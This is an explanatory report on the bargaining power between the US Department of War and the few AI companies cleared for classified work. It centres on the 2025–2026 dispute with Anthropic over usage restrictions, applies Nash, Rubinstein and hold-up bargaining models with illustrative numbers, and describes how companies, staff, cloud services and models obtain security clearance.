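# Bargaining power between governments and the few AI companies cleared for classified work

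## The buyer, the sellers and the classified networks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The US military has contracts with four American companies that build them: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Since 2024, defence and intelligence agencies have used such models for tasks ranging from filling in travel forms to planning military operations. Some of this work involves classified information, which must stay on closed government networks. A model may run on those networks only after officials have approved the company, its staff, its software and the computers that host the model. Together these approvals make up accreditation, and the few companies whose models have it, either directly or through a partner's platform, are cleared vendors.

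For a time the US defence department, or Pentagon, relied on one AI company, Anthropic, whose model Claude it used for classified work. In late 2025 the department, which had taken the name Department of War for official use that year, fell out with Anthropic because the company wanted to forbid the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts as a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. The lawsuits have made emails, sworn statements and internal memos public, so outsiders can follow the negotiation in unusual detail.

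### Who buys

Different parts of the Pentagon buy AI models in different ways. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signs agreements directly with model developers, while commands and services also get models inside software from other companies. For example, CDAO (2025) said in July 2025 that the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, use general-purpose models through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage.

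Neither side disputes that US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the first of two court cases over the exclusion to reach a final ruling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that his company was the first to deploy frontier models at the National Laboratories, the Energy Department's research centres, some of which design nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the weapons stockpile, also had work under way with Anthropic. According to the court record, it sent the company stop-work orders once the dispute broke out.

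Civilian agencies are buyers too. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, reached an agreement with Anthropic to make Claude available to all three branches of government. Defence contractors are also customers, and some of what they sell to the government contains Claude or was built with it. An agency can therefore depend on a model it did not buy from the developer.

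These buyers do not always act together, and an agency may still want a company's model while the wider government is in dispute with that company. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. By April, according to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The reports are second-hand, but the government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it called an intolerable risk.

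### Who sells, and how a model reaches a user

A developer such as Anthropic trains the model. A cloud host supplies the computers that run it, and for classified data those computers must be in government-approved facilities. An integrator builds the software that the soldier or analyst uses and connects the model to the data in it. The most important integrator here is Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business. One company can fill more than one role. Google, for example, develops Gemini and sells it to the government through its own cloud business.

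Claude reached the classified networks through partners. In a November 2024 news report, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*, an Anthropic executive described the product as Claude "within Palantir on AWS" (AWS is Amazon's cloud business). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used partners' platforms to access Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers.

The U.S. District Court described how a model reaches operational use. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government and answers for everyone working under it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations, in which they give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with what people produce. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises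 these tests, but it responds to feedback. The model goes into operational use only after approval. Anthropic can't update it the way ordinary software is updated, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the new model goes through testing again.

When a model is supplied through another company's platform, the company that wrote the rules for using it may have no direct contract with the people using it. Anthropic's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, applied on the Pentagon's classified systems because the platform partners had agreed to it. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained in March 2026 that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude during a military operation, he pointed to the terms of the company's contract with "our Prime contractor". An Anthropic executive had raised the question with a software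 vendor, and the remark still became part of the Pentagon's case against the company. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A disagreement between developer and government thus passes through a third company, which has its own contract to protect and would have to rebuild its software if the model were removed.

### Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret

The US government classifies information by the damage its disclosure could do to national security. Disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Each level has its own networks, separate from the public internet, and people need a matching clearance to use them. Much government information, such as personnel files, logistics and draft policy, is sensitive but not classified.

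The Pentagon rates cloud services by Impact Level (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data up to Secret, one step below Top Secret. A model approved only up to IL5 may do many office tasks but may not process Secret documents. In June 2025 Claude received approval for IL4 and IL5 work, the highest levels for unclassified data. Anthropic restricts its Claude Gov models to people who work in classified environments, and its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, described them as already in use at the highest level of US national security. A person familiar with the product told reporters that it could operate in Top Secret settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

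Anthropic says, in Amodei's statement, that it reached the classified networks before its rivals. Michael's account from the Pentagon's side supports the part of this that matters for bargaining. He told reporters in September 2026 that "one of the mistakes" was that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael had no motive to flatter Anthropic, whose exclusion he had recommended in writing. His remark must concern the classified side, because by then the Pentagon had been running Google's Gemini on its unclassified systems for months.

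### GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System

Those unclassified systems centre on GenAI.mil, a portal where staff can use commercial models under government security rules. The Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Gemini as the first model. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are approved at IL5. People use the portal to chat with a model, work on files and set up small assistants for repetitive jobs.

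GenAI.mil has fewer features than the products the same companies sell to the public. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no programming interface, no way to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own) and no connection to the user's inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the same person expected the portal to improve. But it does suggest that putting a model on a government network doesn't guarantee getting full value from it.

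The Pentagon runs the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for bringing military data together so that analysts and commanders can act on it, on classified networks. Maginative's *Anthropic's New Government AI Models Signal the Defense Tech Gold Rush* put its value to the Pentagon at over $1 billion. CDAO lists Maven among the platforms with AI models embedded in them, which means that the model works on the data where it is already stored. GenAI.mil users, by contrast, pick a model in a chat window. Until 2026 Maven's model was Claude. Michael said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, that about 90 per cent of the whole classified transition was complete, and that he expected the rest by the end of the month.

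The dispute began over GenAI.mil, an unclassified chat portal, but came to endanger the classified work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on the portal when, according to the U.S. District Court, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions and kept two. Gemini was about to go live on the portal anyway, but the Pentagon had no other model for classified work.

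### The July 2025 awards

The Pentagon nominally had four suppliers before these events. On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon may spend up to that ceiling but has not committed to doing so, and even one company's full $200 million would be less than a fifth of Maven's reported value.

The companies were to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps, for intelligence, warfighting and office work. The Pentagon did not name the missions, as Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reports that the work was to run for two years under prototype "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard federal procurement rules and let an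 agency move faster.

The news site The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Those prototypes later became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The pages include a contract covering OpenAI's classified deployment, but in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other three companies' equivalents, so outsiders cannot yet compare the terms.

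Four vendors held equal awards in the summer of 2025, but Anthropic was, for practical purposes, the only one on the classified side. A prototype agreement pays a company to build and test something. Putting a model in front of an analyst on a Secret network also takes accreditation, a host and usually an integrator. Anthropic already had Claude Gov running through its partners in July 2025, and the Pentagon did not have other models doing the same classified work until 2026.

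### Chronology

The dates below come mainly from the U.S. District Court and, for the appeal, from the docket summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

- 2024: US intelligence and defence agencies begin using Claude.
- March 2025: The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov through partners' platforms.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
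- December 2025: The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- 3 March 2026: Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies for classified work, the subject of DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).
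- 27 August 2026: The federal district court in California rules the measures against Anthropic unlawful.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholds the company's exclusion under a different law.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The two-to-one ruling in September lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The request for a rehearing was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

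Three days before the February break, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told him that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. Yet the order that followed gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude in the meantime. Each side had something the other needed, and neither could be sure how long that would last.

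## A bargaining model with one buyer and few sellers

At the start of 2026 the market for frontier models on classified networks came close to a bilateral monopoly, a market with one buyer and one seller. Many different prices in such a market would leave both sides better off than no deal. The two sides have to bargain over the price because the buyer can't turn to a competitor when the seller asks too much, as it could in an ordinary market.

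Economists developed bargaining theories mostly to explain prices and wages. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over terms of use, but the same reasoning applies if we can put a number on how much those terms matter to each side.

### How two parties split a gain

The standard answer comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties who could both gain from an agreement but have to settle how to share the gain. Each has a fallback, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

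(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utility, or satisfaction, that the first and second parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks. Each bracket is one party's gain over having no deal. Neither bracket can be negative, because a party that would lose from a deal would refuse it.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a reasonable division should meet. The parties should not settle on one deal if another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. Nash proved that only the deal with the largest product meets all these conditions, whatever scale each party uses for its utility. He also assumed that both parties are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows exactly what the other wants. These are strong assumptions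 for a government and a company negotiating over classified work.

When money can change hands, the rule simplifies to splitting the total gain over the fallbacks equally. Suppose a product is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c to supply. If the buyer's fallback is worth d and the seller's is worth zero, equal gains require a price of (v + c − d) / 2. A buyer who improves its fallback by two dollars therefore pays one dollar less. The economist Eric Rasmusen gives an intuitive reason for equal division. The party with the bigger share loses more if the talks collapse, so it has less reason to be tough.

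Bargaining without money can produce a lopsided and wasteful result. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack only 5. Bill gives up the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, because he has nothing better to offer. If they could use money, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each man would gain 9. Similarly, when a contract's price is fixed, one side can end up conceding a term that it values more than the other side does.

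### Patience as a source of power

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) adds the haggling that Nash left out. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can continue indefinitely, but both lose something by waiting.

Suppose that a share received one round later is worth only a fraction b of its present value to the buyer, and a fraction s to the seller. A fraction close to 1 means a patient player. Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and y the seller's share when the seller proposes. A seller who refuses the buyer's offer can get y in the next round, which is worth s × y today, so the buyer offers exactly that much and no more: 1 − x = s × y. The seller reasons the same way about the buyer, so 1 − y = b × x. Solving the two equations gives the buyer

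x = (1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

With illustrative values of 0.8 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer gets about 36 per cent of the pie even though it goes first. If the seller goes first, the seller gets about 71 per cent. The advantage of going first disappears as the gap between offers shrinks. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reports that, in that limit, a player who loses value from waiting twice as fast as the other gets one third of the pie. If each round instead costs each player a fixed sum, the player with the lower cost takes everything, or everything except the cost of one round.

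The Pentagon has shown vendors that it dislikes waiting. A commentary from the University of Oxford quotes a memorandum in which the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the Pentagon kept using Claude under the old terms while it argued about new ones, so in the short run delay hurt it less than the memorandum suggests. A deadline backed by a threat, such as the one Anthropic faced in February 2026, makes delay harmful to the vendor instead.

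### When an alternative matters

Nash's formula requires a value for each party's fallback, and people often use whatever that party could get by going elsewhere. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) argue that the right value depends on why the parties settle. If they settle because they fear that some outside event will end the talks, the fallback is what each would have after the collapse. If they settle because they would lose by waiting, the fallback is what each gets while the dispute continues.

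Under what economists call the outside option principle, an offer from another supplier sets a minimum for the buyer's share but is not the starting point for bargaining. The buyer can leave and take the offer, so it will never accept less than the offer is worth. But if the buyer already expects to get more by staying, its threat to leave is not credible, and the other supplier has no effect on the price.

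Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). They compared the usual method, which treats the alternative as the fallback, with the prediction that the alternative matters only if a bargainer would really go elsewhere. The second prediction did well. But in the experiment, no superior could cancel the talks. In the Pentagon's case the president could, and did. An official who expects this has to count the alternative supplier as the department's fallback, so it belongs in the formula.

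During a dispute the parties usually keep dealing with each other, and their behaviour affects what each gets in the meantime. Busch and Wen analysed this in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* and found that rational, fully informed parties may still delay agreement, provided they are patient enough. So a long and damaging dispute does not prove that either side miscalculated.

### Hold-up and switching costs

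*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), explains how a buyer can start with many possible sellers and end up with one. Once a buyer and a seller have made investments that are useful only in dealing with each other, they depend on each other, and the buyer no longer has many competing bidders, even when the contract comes up for renewal. The Pentagon was in that position because it nominally had four vendors but only one for classified work.

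Such investments expose whoever made them to hold-up, in which the other side demands better terms once the money is spent. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press leased to a newspaper for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs its owner $1,500 a day, and buying and installing it costs $4,000 a day, so the owner breaks even. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The newspaper can then plead hard times and push the rent down by nearly $2,000 a day, even though neither the press nor the market has changed. The owner will accept because the reduced rent is still slightly more than another publisher would pay.

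The press owner can do the same in reverse. If the newspaper can't quickly get another press, the owner can invent breakdowns, or threaten to pull the press out, and demand a higher rent. The threat works even if carrying it out would break the contract, because a court takes time and the newspaper has to come out tomorrow. Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers, who could wait longer for printing, did not.

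Both sides of the Pentagon dispute had reason to fear hold-up. The Pentagon had built classified work around Claude, and a company that could forbid some uses might later forbid more. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* describes this as the department's real worry, since by all accounts Anthropic was not objecting to any current military use. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026), an opinion piece, blames the government for signing the first contract before settling the terms and warns of dependence on systems whose "rules can change after the fact". Anthropic could make a similar complaint. It had trained special models and worked through the approvals on the understanding that its usage policy applied, and then the Pentagon told it to drop the policy.

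Williamson argues that all complex contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation that will matter, so even a detailed contract gives only partial protection. Klein and colleagues add that some kinds of quality are almost impossible to specify. Parties therefore also rely on goodwill, with each behaving well because it wants the other's future business. Courts remain a last resort, and Williamson notes that the possibility of appealing to them limits how far either side can push a threat.

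Switching costs are everything a buyer must spend or forgo to replace one supplier with another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to investments specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again for a new one. Sellers therefore compete hard for new customers and recover the money later through high prices, a pattern he calls "bargain-then-ripoff". In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later high price. Klemperer thinks the outcome is usually worse than this, and that switching costs tend to raise sellers' profits and keep new firms out.

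Either side can also make an introductory offer through generous contract terms. A vendor may accept loose wording to win an account and tighten it later, and a government may accept a vendor's usage policy to get a model quickly, then renegotiate once the vendor depends on the account.

### A worked example

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. They are in arbitrary units and do not estimate the value of Claude or of any contract.

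An incumbent vendor's model is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 10 to supply. No other vendor has clearance. If the talks fail, the buyer uses older software and more staff, an option worth 40 to the buyer, and the vendor gets nothing. The deal creates 100 − 10 = 90, which is 50 more than the two sides would get without it. They split that gain equally, so the vendor receives its cost plus 25, a price of 35.

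Now a rival gets clearance for a model worth 85, which it sells at its cost of 10. Switching would cost the buyer 30 in new software, testing and training. The buyer's fallback becomes 85 − 10 − 30 = 45, and the incumbent's price falls only to 32.5. If the switching cost drops to 5, the fallback rises to 70 and the incumbent's price falls to 20.

| Illustrative case | Buyer's fallback | Price | Buyer's net benefit | Vendor's profit | Price if the alternative is only a floor |
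|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleared rival | 40 | 35 | 65 | 25 | 55 |
| Rival, switching cost 30 | 45 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Rival, switching cost 5 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 30 |

The last column applies the outside option principle, assuming that both sides get nothing while they are deadlocked. They split the whole 90 equally, so the buyer gets 45 unless it can do better by leaving, and a rival that is expensive to switch to does not change the split. The two methods give different prices, but under both, the rival's clearance does little for the buyer until switching becomes cheap.

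### Putting a use restriction into the deal

Suppose the vendor wants a use restriction, a term that bars the buyer from certain uses. The restriction lowers the model's value to the buyer by 15, to 85. Dropping it would mean a loss of 40 to the vendor, because staff would leave, customers would object, or the vendor believes the use is wrong. There is again no rival, and the price can move freely.

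If the restriction stays, the price is 27.5, the buyer nets 57.5 and the vendor nets 17.5. If the restriction is removed, the vendor needs a price of 55 to cover its extra cost, and the buyer nets 45 and the vendor 5. Both do better with the restriction, which the vendor in effect buys with a discount of 7.5 on the original price of 35.

This is an example of an argument that Williamson credits to the economist Ronald Coase: parties who can bargain without cost reach the efficient arrangement, no matter who holds the right at the start. Bargaining power affects only who pays. If the restriction had cost the buyer 40 and the vendor 15, they would have dropped it.

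Even a threat of punishment does not change that. Nash's 1950 paper excluded such threats because it assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets each party first commit to what it will do if the talks fail, and the parties then bargain from the fallbacks those threats create. If the buyer can impose an expected penalty of 50 on a vendor who refuses a deal, the vendor's fallback falls from 0 to −50.

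| Illustrative case, no rival, free price | Price | Buyer's net benefit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the restriction, no penalty | 27.5 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
| Drop the restriction, no penalty | 55 | 45 | 5 |
| Keep the restriction, expected penalty 50 | 2.5 | 82.5 | −7.5 |
| Drop the restriction, expected penalty 50 | 30 | 70 | −20 |

The buyer gains 25 from the threat, all of it in money. The restriction stays in place, and the vendor supplies the model at a loss to avoid a worse outcome.

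Prices in government contracts often can't move like this. The July 2025 awards set their ceilings before the Pentagon asked Anthropic for "all lawful uses", and a developer whose model reaches users through an integrator may not control what the agency pays. So in this case the price is fixed at 20, and the rival offers its model without any restriction.

The buyer nets 85 − 20 = 65 if it accepts the restriction. If it switches to the rival, it nets 75 minus the switching cost, so it accepts the restriction only if switching costs at least 10.

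The vendor earns 10 on the sale if the restriction stays in place. Dropping the restriction costs it 40, so it would lose 30 on the sale. Losing the customer would leave it with 0, so the threat of a lost sale is never enough to make it drop the restriction. It yields only if the expected penalty for refusing exceeds 30. If the penalty is 100 and has a one-half chance of being upheld in court, the expected penalty is 50 and the vendor yields. If the chance is one-quarter, the expected penalty is 25 and the vendor refuses.

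When the price cannot adjust, bargaining power affects the contract terms instead. Both sides would have kept the restriction if the price were flexible, but now whether it stays depends on the buyer's switching cost and on how the vendor expects a court to rule.

A threat can also hurt the buyer. With a switching cost of 30, a buyer that carries out its threat and moves to the rival nets 45, compared with 65 if it had accepted the restriction. If the vendor yields, the buyer nets 80. Threatening is therefore worth the risk only if the chance that the vendor yields is better than four in seven. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out more generally that a threat works only if the other side believes it would be carried out, and that an opponent can otherwise dismiss it as "mere bombast".

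### Values and precedent

The example sets the vendor's cost of dropping the restriction at 40, which assumes that a large enough payment could make up for it. Amodei rejected that assumption in a statement Anthropic published on 26 February 2026, writing that the Pentagon's threats "do not change our position". If that is literally true, the cost is infinite, and no payment or penalty could make the company drop the restriction. The company's conduct supports a narrower claim. It had already bargained away most of its restrictions, so only the last two had a very high price or were not for sale at any price.

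The buyer may also have a principle at stake. Amodei estimated that Anthropic already allowed about 98 to 99 per cent of possible uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't account for how important each use is. If it is right, the restriction blocks few of the Pentagon's possible uses. But an official who thinks no vendor should have a veto over lawful military action will object however few uses the veto covers. If both sides treat the clause as a matter of principle, no agreement is better for both than their fallbacks, so each takes its fallback.

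Precedent also changes the calculation. The Pentagon deals with several AI companies, and the others can ask for any term it grants to one. If the restriction costs the buyer 15 with each of four vendors, the total cost of conceding it is 60, which is more than the vendor's 40. Precedent can also make a threat credible when it would not be worth carrying out in a single deal. Carrying out the threat against one vendor costs the buyer 20 in the example, but saves 45 if it stops the three others from making the same demand.

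There is evidence that the Pentagon reasoned this way. According to Anthropic's statement, the Pentagon said it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use", a rule for all vendors. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI had by then agreed to Pentagon contracts. The Oxford commentary notes that the department could have ended the contract or reopened it to competition, and interprets the supply chain risk designation as an attempt to rewrite the terms for the whole industry. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". A later appeals ruling upheld the company's exclusion, but under a different law.

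*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes from Lin's ruling that a customer may reject a vendor's terms and buy elsewhere, which is its fallback in the model, but may not punish the vendor outside the transaction for refusing. If courts follow this distinction, the buyer keeps its fallback, but a penalty is less likely to stand.

### Private information and reputation

Neither side knew how strong the other's bargaining position was. Amodei could not check how soon the other vendors Hegseth mentioned would be ready for classified work, and the Pentagon could not tell how strongly Anthropic really objected. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the refusal the most consequential decision the company has made, but leaves open whether it came from institutional commitment, commercial positioning or an attempt to reach a compromise.

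Suppose a seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to them, but know only the range in which the other's value lies. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that if the ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade every time the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises them or someone takes part against their own interest. Each side can gain by misstating its value, so sellers ask for too much, buyers offer too little, and some deals that would have helped both sides fail.

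In their example, both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Each side names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller whose true value is 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer whose true value is 60 does best to offer about 48, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have given them a gain of 20 to share. This procedure is the best available for the example, but the parties trade only when their values are at least 25 apart. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals but only about 16 per cent of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the small ones.

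Garratt and Pycia (*Efficient Bilateral Trade*, 2014) showed that the impossibility of efficient trade depends on an assumption about how people value money. With other preferences, efficient trade is possible if what people want does not depend too strongly on their private information. That condition seems unlikely to hold in a dispute where the private information was how much each side cared.

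A vendor's refusal is some evidence of how much it values the restriction. In the fixed-price example, a vendor yields whenever dropping the restriction costs it less than the profit of 10 plus the expected penalty. A vendor that only pretends to care, and whose true cost is 5, gives in without any penalty. One that still refuses when it faces an expected penalty of 50 either has a cost above 60 or thinks the penalty will not stand. In February 2026 the Pentagon could not tell which explanation applied to Anthropic, because the company went to court within weeks and had good reason to expect that it might win.

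A dispute between a government and one vendor also affects others through reputation. Klein and colleagues argue that partners stay honest mainly because they fear losing future business, and they note that investors hold back from countries whose governments change the rules after the money is spent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argues similarly that American defence contractors now face more regulatory risk if they build on American AI than if they build on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If a government wins a clause this way, vendors may ask for more money or better guarantees in the next negotiation before they invest in clearance.

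A vendor forced to work can also do the work badly. Understanding AI argues that the government might force Anthropic to train a new model but could not force it to train a good one, since the company would be unlikely to assign its best researchers to it. In the example, an unrestricted model is worth 100 and a restricted one 85. If compulsion lowers the unrestricted model's value by more than 15, the buyer ends up with a worse model than the restricted one it refused.

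## How a model gets cleared, and why few have been

In the worked example, a rival vendor got clearance immediately and at no cost. A real vendor needs approvals from different officials for the company, its employees, its cloud service, the network and the model.

| Approval | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon | The company's access to classified information |
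| Personnel clearance | The government, usually after a DCSA investigation | One employee |
| FedRAMP authorisation | A programme office in the General Services Administration (GSA) | A cloud service that handles unclassified federal data |
| Impact Level | The Pentagon, through its Defense Information Systems Agency | A cloud service that handles Pentagon data of a given sensitivity |
| Authority to operate | The official responsible for the network | One system on one network |
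| Model evaluation | The cloud host and the Pentagon | Each new model version |

Vendors can pursue several of these at once, and the order varies. National security customers were using Anthropic's models before Claude had the top approvals for unclassified work.

### Clearing the company and its staff

DCSA handles security for an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of the federal government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. So one Pentagon agency decides whether to clear nearly every company that wants classified work, even when the customer is a civilian department.

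Despite its name, a facility clearance is a judgement on a company, and DCSA looks at who owns and controls that company. Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that federal rules set nine conditions, including a real need for classified access, a record of integrity, cleared people in three named posts and no disqualifying foreign ownership. DCSA also decides which other influential people need clearances, who can include an investor with a board veto. If foreign owners have influence, the agency may require an agreement that limits it. Negotiating one adds to the wait, according to Cooley GO's law firm guide, *Facility security clearance basics*.

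Checks on foreign ownership continue after a company is cleared. Companies have 30 days to report changes, and a speaker at a March 2026 meeting asked for longer because the details take time to compile, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). The rule is probably a greater burden for AI developers, which often take on new investors, than for established defence contractors.

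A company can't apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or a company that already has clearance must sponsor it, and DCSA rejects requests that don't show a genuine need for classified access. A company can often bid for classified work before it has a clearance, but it needs one to do the work. An established contractor, such as a cloud host, can therefore choose whether to sponsor an AI developer.

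DCSA publishes no average processing time because, it says, the wait depends on too many variables. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in the company's favour. Paperwork generally causes much of the delay. DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 per cent of them as incomplete, often because a company has sent a chart of its managers instead of its owners. In 2023 the average package for a new or upgraded clearance went through 2.5 rounds, JD Supra reported.

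The government charges no fee for clearance, but the company pays for what the rules require, such as security officers, an insider-threat programme and secure document handling. It needs further approval to store classified material on its own premises, and DCSA must authorise any computer system there that processes it. A company can avoid much of this by working at someone else's site. About 40 per cent of cleared facilities hold no classified material.

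None of the eight specific conditions covers a company's terms of sale, although the ninth lets DCSA add its own requirements. When DCSA cleared Anthropic, the company's usage policy already restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the clearance did not guarantee that the Pentagon would keep accepting those restrictions.

Employees need clearances of their own. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, only the government can grant one, and people who aren't US citizens generally can't get one, although a few get limited access. A developer that recruits researchers from around the world can therefore put only some of them on classified work. The engineers who know a model best may be unable to see how it fails on a classified network.

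The wait for staff clearances is long enough to matter in a negotiation. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) put it at 156 days for a contractor's Secret clearance, counting only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives a government-wide figure of 205 days for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025. The official numbers are slightly unreliable, since a government council first gave 104 days for Secret clearances in that quarter and later printed 92 without mentioning the change. About 80 per cent of people being vetted can start work on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), so a company doesn't have to wait the whole period before starting work.

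### Approving the cloud service, the network and the model

GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. Agencies can reuse the results instead of starting again. On the traditional route, an agency sponsors the service, an independent assessor examines it and the programme office reviews the package. FedRAMP's levels were Low, Moderate and High until 2026, when it began to rename them as classes.

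Data on FedRAMP costs are poor. GAO found in January 2024 that estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies and companies counted different things. Thirteen providers reported spending a total of $12.4 million on initial approval, an average of about $950,000, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO report details FedRAMP ATO challenges and costs* (2024). Individual costs ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Even the highest is less than 2 per cent of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards.

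Software that handles Pentagon data also needs approval at an Impact Level (IL). In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon approved Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 together. Under its 2026 agreements, the Pentagon plans to put AI software on classified systems at IL6 and the higher IL7, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

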